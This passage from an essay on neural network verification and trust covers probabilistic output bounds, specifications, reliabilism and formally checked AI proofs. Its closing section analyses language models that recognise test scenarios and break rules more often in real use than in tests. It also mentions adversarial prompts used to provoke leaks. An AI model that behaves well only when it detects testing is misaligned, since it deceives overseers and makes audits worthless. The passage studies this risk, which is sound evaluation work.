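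For 90 of the prompts, the chain contained at least one valid molecule. Averaged over these prompts, complete strings had a probability of 0.248 and valid molecules a probability of 0.084, so about 66% of the probability of complete strings (1 − 0.084/0.248) went to chemically invalid ones. For another 94 prompts, all the complete strings were invalid, and for the remaining 16, the chain contained no complete strings.

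These figures describe the kept strings, which may differ a lot from what the model usually writes. Even for the 90 prompts, about three quarters of the probability (0.752) never reached a complete string. If all of it led to valid molecules, their average probability would be 0.084 + 0.752, or about 0.84. The certified range of 0.084 to about 0.84 therefore does not show that most of the model's molecules are invalid. A generator that can write millions of different molecules has to give most of them probabilities far below one in 10,000, and the program prunes those, so the complete strings that remain are probably unusually short.

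For 110 prompts, Spieker and colleagues also found no valid molecule among the strings they kept in their chains. They write that the model never produces one for these prompts, but the chains don't rule out valid molecules among the strings they left out.

### Larger models and longer outputs

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, had already tried the approach on models of up to 7 billion parameters, for outputs of two to ten tokens. In one test, they extended the phrase "The player won because" by five tokens and measured how likely the text was to lean towards male or female terms. At each step they kept the most probable tokens until their combined probability reached 0.8, with a maximum of 15 tokens. For the model Mistral-7B, this produced up to 260,000 states and took over 13 hours. The probability was 0.0365 for male terms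 and 0.0030 for female terms, which they describe as a bias towards men. But keeping 0.8 of the probability at each of five steps can leave as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, in the chain. The omitted outputs, with up to 67% of the probability, could easily reverse a difference of three percentage points, and they gave no upper bound.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute sound lower and upper bounds for much larger models. Their program also builds a tree of prefixes, but instead of using a fixed threshold for each token, it always expands the most probable unfinished prefix next. The lower bound is the total probability of the complete outputs that meet the requirement, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total for those that violate it. Both bounds hold after every step, so the user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that expands one prefix at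 a time can resolve all prefixes above a given probability with fewer runs of the network.

They illustrate this with a model that writes a command to list files. The requirement forbids commands that delete files, change permissions or touch the password file. After eight runs of the network, the acceptable outputs found so far have a total probability of 0.58, and a command that deletes a home directory has a probability of 0.09. The probability of an acceptable command is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91.

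| Study | Largest model | Longest output | Bounds on the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb | 7 billion parameters | 10 tokens | none stated |
| Spieker and colleagues | 87 million | 20 tokens | lower and upper |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 70 billion | 32 tokens | lower and upper |

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on prompts designed to provoke leaked email addresses, insecure code or toxic text. They call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable output is below 0.9, and safe otherwise. On the toxicity prompts, they proved 279 of 300 risky for Llama-3.3-70B and 54 for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The insecure-code prompts were harder to settle, with 120 to 161 of the 300 left undecided for each model. Checking a prompt took about two minutes.

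The comparison method drew outputs at random and added up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, which also gives sound bounds. On the toxicity prompts, the program proved 7.6 times as many cases risky as this method did, with less than a quarter of the computation. Random sampling keeps drawing the same probable outputs, and repeats don't tighten the bounds.

These bounds apply to the actual weights but only to one prompt at a time. To make a claim about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled prompts at random from a collection of requests combined with adversarial instructions. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the combinations in the privacy test are risky for each model. The 95% accounts only for the random choice of prompts, since the bound for each prompt involves no sampling.

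Longer outputs are the main obstacle. In Spieker and colleagues' method, if each step loses 0.5% of the remaining probability, 8% is missing after 16 tokens and over 99% after 1,000. Expanding the most probable prefix first doesn't avoid the problem. If the tokens of a 500-token answer have a geometric mean probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, and a verifier would have to collect an enormous number of such answers to prove that a prompt is safe. In the BEAVER tests, an output counted as complete once it reached the limit of 16 or 32 tokens, so the bounds don't cover the rest of a longer answer.

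Proving that a prompt is risky can be easier, because a violation may occur early and no later token can undo it. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) concentrate on proving risk in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They compare the model's activations on harmful and harmless answers to find a direction associated with harm, and use it to steer the search towards harmful outputs. They then add up the probabilities that the original, unsteered model gives to the harmful outputs found, which gives a lower bound on the probability of harm. A poor direction makes the search slower but cannot make the bound wrong. In one example, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produced no harmful output, so its lower bound was zero. As Wadhwa and colleagues note, a lower bound on harm can never show that a prompt is safe.

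Models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder still to verify, because the reasoning can be long. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and bounded only the answer that followed. In the code test, when the reasoning contained a secure draft of the code, the answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. Someone who approved the answers based on the reasoning would have missed these violations.

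### Who writes the specification

In the molecule study, all the chemistry comes from RDKit, which marks each complete string as valid or invalid. PRISM then adds up the probabilities of the marked strings. A different checker would leave the tree unchanged but might change the figure of 0.084. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that RDKit's check, though the one chemists accept, is not strictly a formal specification.

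Wadhwa and colleagues likewise state that their guarantees are relative to the chosen "oracle", the program that accepts or rejects an output. For leaked addresses, the oracle checks for any of 3,294 real email addresses, and for code it applies a set of rules for insecure patterns. Anyone can read these and judge whether they are sensible. For toxicity, the oracle is a trained classifier called Detoxify, which rejects any text that scores 0.5 or higher. This makes the specification itself opaque, which is the problem verification was supposed to get around. The bounds on how often Detoxify accepts an output are sound, but whether it recognises toxic text has to be tested.

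People also have to choose the required probability. Developers usually call a single invalid output from an ordinary program a bug, but under the definition above, a prompt can count as safe even if one answer in ten leaks an address. A user might reasonably demand a much stricter limit, and the method doesn't determine which limit is right.

### Whether a trained model implements a specification

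The philosophers Nicola Angius and Alessio Plebe argue that trained models do not implement specifications the way programs do. They contrast coding, in which programmers write instructions to meet a specification, with "curing", in which developers look after the data that a network learns from. The network's behavior depends much more on the data than on the algorithms. Angius and Plebe conclude that we can assess a trained model only by how well it performs in experiments and cannot call it correct or incorrect.

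Their argument assumes an intentional theory of function, on which an artifact's function is what its designer or user intends it to do. On a causal theory, its function is whatever it is physically able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a phone app that should block call centres but starts blocking the user's contacts. The causal theory implies that the app has acquired a new function. The intentional theory lets us call this a fault, but it also requires a connection between the intention and the artifact's structure. In ordinary software, people turn the intention into a specification, then an algorithm, then code, and they can check each step against the one before. Nobody works through such steps to get from a requirement to a network's weights.

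The manufacturing planner is evidence for much of this. Its developers did not explicitly train it to follow the ordering rule, and when they trained it on three times as many examples, the share of parts for which it was certified to produce a correctly ordered plan rose from 25% to 97%. Similarly, there is no line of code to correct if the molecule generator writes a carbon atom with five bonds.

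Such models could still be correct or incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Raymond Turner's view that "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact", so a mismatch counts against the artifact. Chemists can give RDKit this authority over an existing generator by discarding the strings RDKit rejects and retraining the generator if there are too many. A factory could also use the ordering rule to reject the 10% checkpoint and choose the 30% one. It would then be selecting a structure for an intended function, although it would be choosing a whole network rather than designing the parts.

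Angius and Plebe could reply that choosing a network is not the same as implementing a specification. That seems right. In practice, programmers who have implemented a rule can usually point to the code that enforces it for every input, whereas the planner needed a new chain for each part. Still, someone can judge whether an output satisfies a rule without knowing how the model came to follow it.

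Their conclusion is stronger when the specification has to cover the whole task. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls full functional correctness an unrealistic goal for deep learning, because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or translate a sentence correctly. It adds that people can often still state particular properties a network should or should not have. The molecule generator fits this description, since "CC" has many wrong continuations but no single right one. The planner is an exception, because a table of 7,840 reference plans would specify its whole task. Developers could check every greedy plan against that table without a Markov chain.

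### The probability of an output and its truth

The theorem bounds how often a model will produce certain outputs, which is easily confused with how likely those outputs are to be true. Suppose a language model answers "Sydney" with probability 0.9 when asked for the capital of Australia. A verifier could prove that this probability lies between 0.89 and 0.91 even though the answer is wrong.

An output can have a low probability because the model has several ways to word the same answer, rather than because it is uncertain of the answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might write "Canberra", "It is Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" with probability 0.3 each, and so give the right answer at least nine times out of ten. To capture this, a requirement has to group outputs by meaning, and someone has to supply the grouping.

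The planner shows that an output can pass a check without being the right answer. Spieker and colleagues considered a user who draws ten plans from the 1% checkpoint at a temperature of 0.5 and keeps one that passes the ordering check. They calculated an average probability of 1.00, to two decimal places, that at least one of the ten passes, but only 0.56 that the reference plan is among them. Even when it is, the ordering check cannot identify it. A molecule that passes RDKit's check may likewise be impossible to make or useless for the chemist's purpose.

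If a reliable checker exists, users can also run it on the output they get to learn whether it meets the requirement, and the earlier bound no longer matters for that output. The bound is useful before there is an output, such as when choosing between two models or deciding how many samples to draw. Wadhwa and colleagues say it also matters for models with public weights, because anyone who runs such a model can remove the filter that would have rejected a harmful answer. For most factual questions that people ask a chatbot, however, no program can tell true answers from false ones. A verifier can still bound the probability of particular wordings, but not the probability that the answer is true.

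## Believing a prediction without opening the model

Most deep networks in use have neither a proof nor an explanation behind them. Doctors, engineers and scientists act on their predictions anyway, usually because the networks did well in tests. People trust many other things on similar grounds. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, asks whether passengers board a plane because they understand the physics or because flying has a strong safety record. Philosophers disagree about whether a deep network's record is enough to justify trusting it.

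### From essential opacity to reliability

Durán and Formanek start from a sceptical argument about computer simulations, which applies equally to networks:

1. To be justified in believing a computed result, a person must have access to every relevant step and be able to survey them all.
2. Human beings cannot do this for most scientific computations, which are therefore essentially opaque.
3. So nobody is justified in believing the results.

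They accept the second step but replace the first with a version of reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Under their version, computational reliabilism, a person's belief about a computation's results is justified if the person holds it because of that computation and the computation is reliable. Goldman illustrates reliabilism with an espresso machine. Tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good if a reliable machine made today's good cup than if an unreliable one made it by luck, and this is true even if the owner doesn't know how the machine works.

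Traditional reliabilists require the process to be reliable, but they don't require the believer to have a reason to think so. Durán and Formanek object that this does not account for the work scientists put into checking their methods. They argue that anyone who calls a computation reliable because of some test must also be able to give reasons for trusting the test. This creates a chain of reasons, and they admit they cannot say where it ends.

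They name four sources of reliability: verification and validation, agreement between differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge because both methods rest on mathematics, but they offer no way to measure how much each source contributes to reliability.

### A classifier for criminal faces

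In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and defends it with a notorious example. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", using more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without a criminal conviction, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954.

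The score is an AUC, the measure that Du and colleagues used for altered speech recordings. It is the chance that the network rates a randomly chosen criminal as more criminal-looking than a randomly chosen non-criminal. Durán takes it to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but the share of correct answers depends on the cutoff between the two classes.

Wu and Zhang also retrained the network on randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result was not just overfitting. When they changed the architecture and retrained every layer, the accuracy stayed high. They also tried to rule out effects of lighting, angle and clothing.

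None of this is a good reason to believe that a stranger is a criminal. Which acts are crimes depends on the law, so if a country legalises a drug, people who still use it stop committing a crime, but their faces don't change. The checks would also have given much the same results if the network had learned an irrelevant difference between the two sets of photographs. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, mention a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Random labels would have ruined its accuracy too, and a different architecture would probably also have relied on the snow.

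Durán concludes that transparency doesn't help here, because justifying an output by pointing to the functions that produced it is circular. That seems unfair to transparency, since Wu and Zhang defended their network with test scores, which anyone can compute without looking inside it. An explanation might have helped, as it did with the wolf classifier, where researchers found that the predictions depended on snow. Durán concedes in a footnote that a supporter of explanation tools could argue this way. Wu and Zhang's network is a better example against relying on accuracy alone, which Durán also rejects.

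### Indicators of reliability

For Durán, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm would give true outputs most of the time over an appropriate range of cases. Its past score is only evidence of this, and if that score were enough, the face classifier might count as reliable. Durán groups the other evidence into three types of indicator and contrasts the classifier with a system from the company BenevolentAI, which researchers used in early 2020 to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19.

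| Type of indicator | Face classifier | BenevolentAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | High test score, stable under retraining | Search method with a good record |
| Scientific practice | No connection to law, psychology or research on crime | Known relations between genes, diseases and drugs |
| Scrutiny by others | Critics objected, and Wu and Zhang published a reply | Critics warned of harm to patients with weak immune systems, and further laboratory tests followed |

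Formal verification can also be an indicator, and Durán mentions it under both technical performance and scientific practice. No single indicator is decisive on this account, but a proof like those for the ACAS Xu networks is decisive for the one property it covers, because it shows that the property holds for every input in the region. It does not establish that the model's answers are right. A verifier could prove that no small change to any of the photographs changes the face classifier's answer, and those answers would still be worthless.

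### From the average to the next case

Reliability is a property of a process over many cases, but a patient wants to know whether one diagnosis is right. The reliability we assign to a single prediction depends heavily on which other cases we group it with. Suppose the face classifier really did correctly classify 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else. About 40% of the people in Wu and Zhang's photographs were criminals, so 93% of those it flagged in such a group would be criminals. In a crowd where one person in a hundred is a criminal, only 16% of those it flagged would be.

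The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whose proposal Grote and colleagues discuss, replies that reliability only has to be local. A process must be reliable in circumstances similar to the actual one, across a wide enough range that its success is not accidental. This is sensible for TaxiNet, which got the heading right in 70% of all test images but only 54% of the dark ones, so a pilot should judge it by the second figure after sunset.

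However, someone has to decide which inputs count as similar to the test cases. This is difficult for images, since a change too small to see can reverse a network's answer. Narrowing the range of inputs also leaves fewer test cases, as happened when Watson and colleagues made separate tables for TaxiNet's bright and dark images. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in only one place and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations in South Korea and Denmark matched the local doctors' best diagnosis in only a fraction of cases. A hospital can therefore justify a policy of using a classifier on its own patients without being able to say which answers are wrong.

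Even the average is easy to overestimate. If developers test one finished network on 1,000 random images, the chance that its measured accuracy is off by more than five percentage points is at most

2 × exp(−2 × 1000 × 0.05²) ≈ 1.3%

Grote and colleagues stress that such guarantees require developers to choose the network before looking at the test data. If they try 100 networks on the same images and keep the best, the limit becomes 100 times as large, or 135%, and guarantees nothing. The best of 100 networks that guess at random between two classes would typically score about 54%. Whole research communities run this risk. Scorzato (2024) points out in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that most research on deep networks uses a few popular image collections as benchmarks. Anyone who reads about results on one of them before designing a network has, strictly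 speaking, already used the test data.

### Whether judging reliability takes understanding

Scorzato's more fundamental objection is that any estimate of a model's error rests on assumptions, including which rival models to take seriously. Infinitely many models fit any given set of data, and they give different predictions for the next case. Physicists can usually state their assumptions, because a few equations cover a very wide range of phenomena. For a deep network, the assumptions are whatever one would need to reproduce its predictions. Nobody knows which details matter, so that means all the weights or the full training recipe. Scorzato defines interpretability as the simplicity of these assumptions and concludes that any plausible assessment of reliability requires it.

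This demand is milder than the one in the sceptical argument. Scorzato agrees that nobody needs to trace the millions of operations in a simulation if a few known equations determine them all.

A reliabilist can correctly reply that the guarantee for 1,000 test images holds whatever is inside the network, provided that later images come from the same source. The remaining problem is that later images may come from a different one. A user who knows that a classifier relies on snow can predict that it will fail in summer, but without that knowledge the user has to guess which of countless possible changes will matter.

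Durán's own example of a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia illustrates this. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically accurate, apparently because hospitals gave them different care. If doctors had sent these patients home because of the prediction, it would have stopped being true. A test on old records could not have revealed this danger, because the patients in those records had received the care. Recognizing it took someone who could see how the model treated asthma and knew how hospitals work.

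Understanding a network is still not always necessary for believing its predictions. Scorzato complains that deep networks almost never come with a domain of application that users can measure. The ACAS Xu networks do, at least for the proved properties, and the proofs did not require interpreting the units. This counts against calling interpretability a general precondition, although so far such proofs work only for networks with few inputs and properties that someone can write down.

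According to Grote and colleagues, the leading explanation tools sometimes contradict each other or are wrong, and an adversary can manipulate them. Someone who trusts a network because of an explanation therefore also needs reasons to trust the explanation. Durán and Formanek's account leaves the same chain of reasons unfinished.

Grote and colleagues suspect that computational reliabilism may assume what it is meant to establish. A model's history of use and experts' trust in it are good evidence of its reliability in a field whose practitioners already know how to handle such models, but the models disrupt the fields they enter. Legal scholars, for example, still dispute how much weight judges should give to an algorithm's estimate of risk, so a judge's trust in the estimate is weak evidence that it is reliable.

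One way to test a medical model without opening it is a randomised trial, in which some doctors use the model, others do not, and researchers compare how their patients fare. Medicine already valued patient outcomes before such models existed. Genin and Grote regard these trials as the ideal but warn that they raise methodological problems that drug trials do not. One likely problem is that developers can update a network after the trial, whereas a drug's formula stays the same.

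### Hypotheses from an opaque model

Scientists often don't need to believe a network's output. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which the hypothesis is tested against evidence. An opaque network does no harm in discovery if the evidence used for justification is independent of the network.

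Duede's first example comes from the mathematics of knots. A knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however you bend the loop without cutting it. Mathematicians suspected that certain geometric invariants were connected to algebraic ones but could not say how. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant, the signature σ, from geometric ones. The network was right for about 78% of knots, compared with 25% for guessing.

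They then measured which inputs mattered most, found three, and combined them into a new quantity called the slope. Their first conjecture about slope and signature was false, as they discovered by constructing knots that violated it. They corrected it and proved that for every hyperbolic knot K (a class defined by the geometry of the space around the knot)

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) / inj(K)³

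where c is a constant and vol and inj are two further geometric quantities. The proof never refers to the network, so the theorem would be just as certain if the network had been right by luck.

In the second example, a network predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks with an AUC of 0.85, while the best existing theory reached 0.583. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three of these quantities accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not considered those three relevant. Duede argues that the improved theory can be justified without relying on the network, because it agrees with basic physics and predicts better than the old one.

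The earthquake case is less clear-cut than the knot case. The three quantities explain where the network predicts aftershocks, but only data from real earthquakes can confirm that they also explain where aftershocks happen. The number of hypotheses tested also matters when confirmation is statistical, whereas a proof holds however many conjectures came before it. If a network generates 1,000 false hypotheses and scientists test each at the usual 5% level, about 50 will pass by chance.

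Duede's argument does not cover cases where the output is itself the finding or the basis of a decision, as with Duede's examples of protein structures and medical diagnoses. Duede holds that a good score on test data is less than most disciplines require in such cases. Duede thinks only transparency could currently fill the gap, a view that directly conflicts with Durán's.

The argument also doesn't cover the cases a model rejects. If a network selects 50 of 10,000 compounds for laboratory testing, experiments can justify belief in the successful ones, but they provide no evidence that the other 9,950 are useless. This may be acceptable for a drug company, but Scorzato mentions compliance work, where it is crucial to know how many cases the model missed.

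### A proof that nobody had to take on trust

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had introduced in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem that Katz and colleagues encoded in a ReLU network. It states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power cn steps, where n is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the main factor in the new algorithm's running time as 2 to the power

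O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction that multiplies n eventually falls below any constant c as n grows, but it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and constant factors ignored, it is 1 for 2¹⁶ variables, 0.75 for 2⁶⁴ and 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶.

People could come to believe this result only through a proof, because no track record could have supported it. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every possible solution unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. The algorithm is therefore no better than brute force on any formula that anyone will ever give it.

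OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, so anyone can check it by machine without trusting the model or the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* makes the same point about another OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid flow.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Szeider did this for the refutation and found that the Lean version correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still strong enough. This check can take work. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a claim about running time so obvious that an earlier post on the same proof had left it out. Formalising it in Lean turned out to be very complicated.

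A proof can pass the check and still be opaque. Impagliazzo called the first version he received completely unreadable, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), and specialists rewrote it before publication. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. Fortnow had not personally verified any of the proofs but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

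Mathematicians have long accepted theorems this way. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls checking every step of a famous lemma as a student and then having nothing to say when asked for the intuition behind it. With some later theorems, Fortnow gave up and trusted the authors and other readers. That is reliabilism in practice. With Lean, people rely on a small checking program instead, and they can read its code. (Fetzer's objection about physical machines applies to the checker too, but anyone can repeat the check on different hardware.)

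Few predictions allow a check as good as this one:

| Output | Independent check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof checker | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Solution to a 3-SAT formula | Substitute the values | Whether formulas without a reported solution have one |
| Computer program | Tests, sometimes verification | Untested cases, errors in the specification |
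| Proposed drug | Laboratory tests and clinical trials | Drugs the model passed over |
| Aftershock forecast | Wait and see | What to do in the meantime |
| Diagnosis | Sometimes a decisive test, such as a biopsy | All patients who do not have the test |

A doctor cannot confirm a network's diagnosis from the diagnosis itself, however carefully it is worded. If a network classifies a shadow on a scan as harmless, a biopsy might show whether that is correct, but hospitals use such a network partly to avoid biopsies and will not perform one on every patient it clears. Treatment can also make a diagnosis harder to check, since a patient who recovers after taking antibiotics may have had a bacterial infection or may have recovered unaided.

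Some predictions are easier to check than others. If a network detects a fracture, it can mark the location for a radiologist to check, but if it detects none, the radiologist has to search the whole image. In other cases there is no time to check, such as when a self-driving car has to brake.

### Tests that a model may recognise

When people can't check a prediction, they rely on the model's record. Its record in tests is evidence about later use only if the model behaves the same way in both. An X-ray classifier cannot distinguish a test from ordinary work if the images are alike, but a language model may detect clues in the text of a test scenario that suggest it is being tested.

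Suppose a model never breaks a rule when it classifies an input as a likely test, but breaks it in 10% of other cases. If it classifies 95% of test inputs this way, testers will observe a failure rate of 0.5%. If it classifies only 20% of real inputs this way, the failure rate in use will be 8%, sixteen times as high. More tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5% rate.

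A test record without failures would also be weaker evidence that such a model is reliable. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure limit the failure rate to about 0.3%. If the model treated only 50 of those tests as real use, the limit on its failure rate in real use rises to about 6%, and even that assumes the 50 tests resemble real cases.

Test results can still be a good guide to a model's behavior in real use when the model detects that it is probably being tested, because it may behave as it otherwise would. They can also be a good guide if the model mistakes real customers' requests for tests just as often. The problem is probably smaller for factual accuracy, since there is less reason for a model to answer a chemistry question differently in a test, but developers would have to check that too.

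Bounds like those of Wadhwa and colleagues rule out luck in the sampling, but if the prompt looks like a test, the bound describes how the model behaves when tested, which may differ from how it behaves in real use. Testers can reduce this difference by using recorded requests from real users.

They can also monitor the model while it is in use. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews and divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation of incidents. If audits become less informative, more depends on monitoring. Monitoring uses real cases, but it can only add to the record after people have started to rely on the model.
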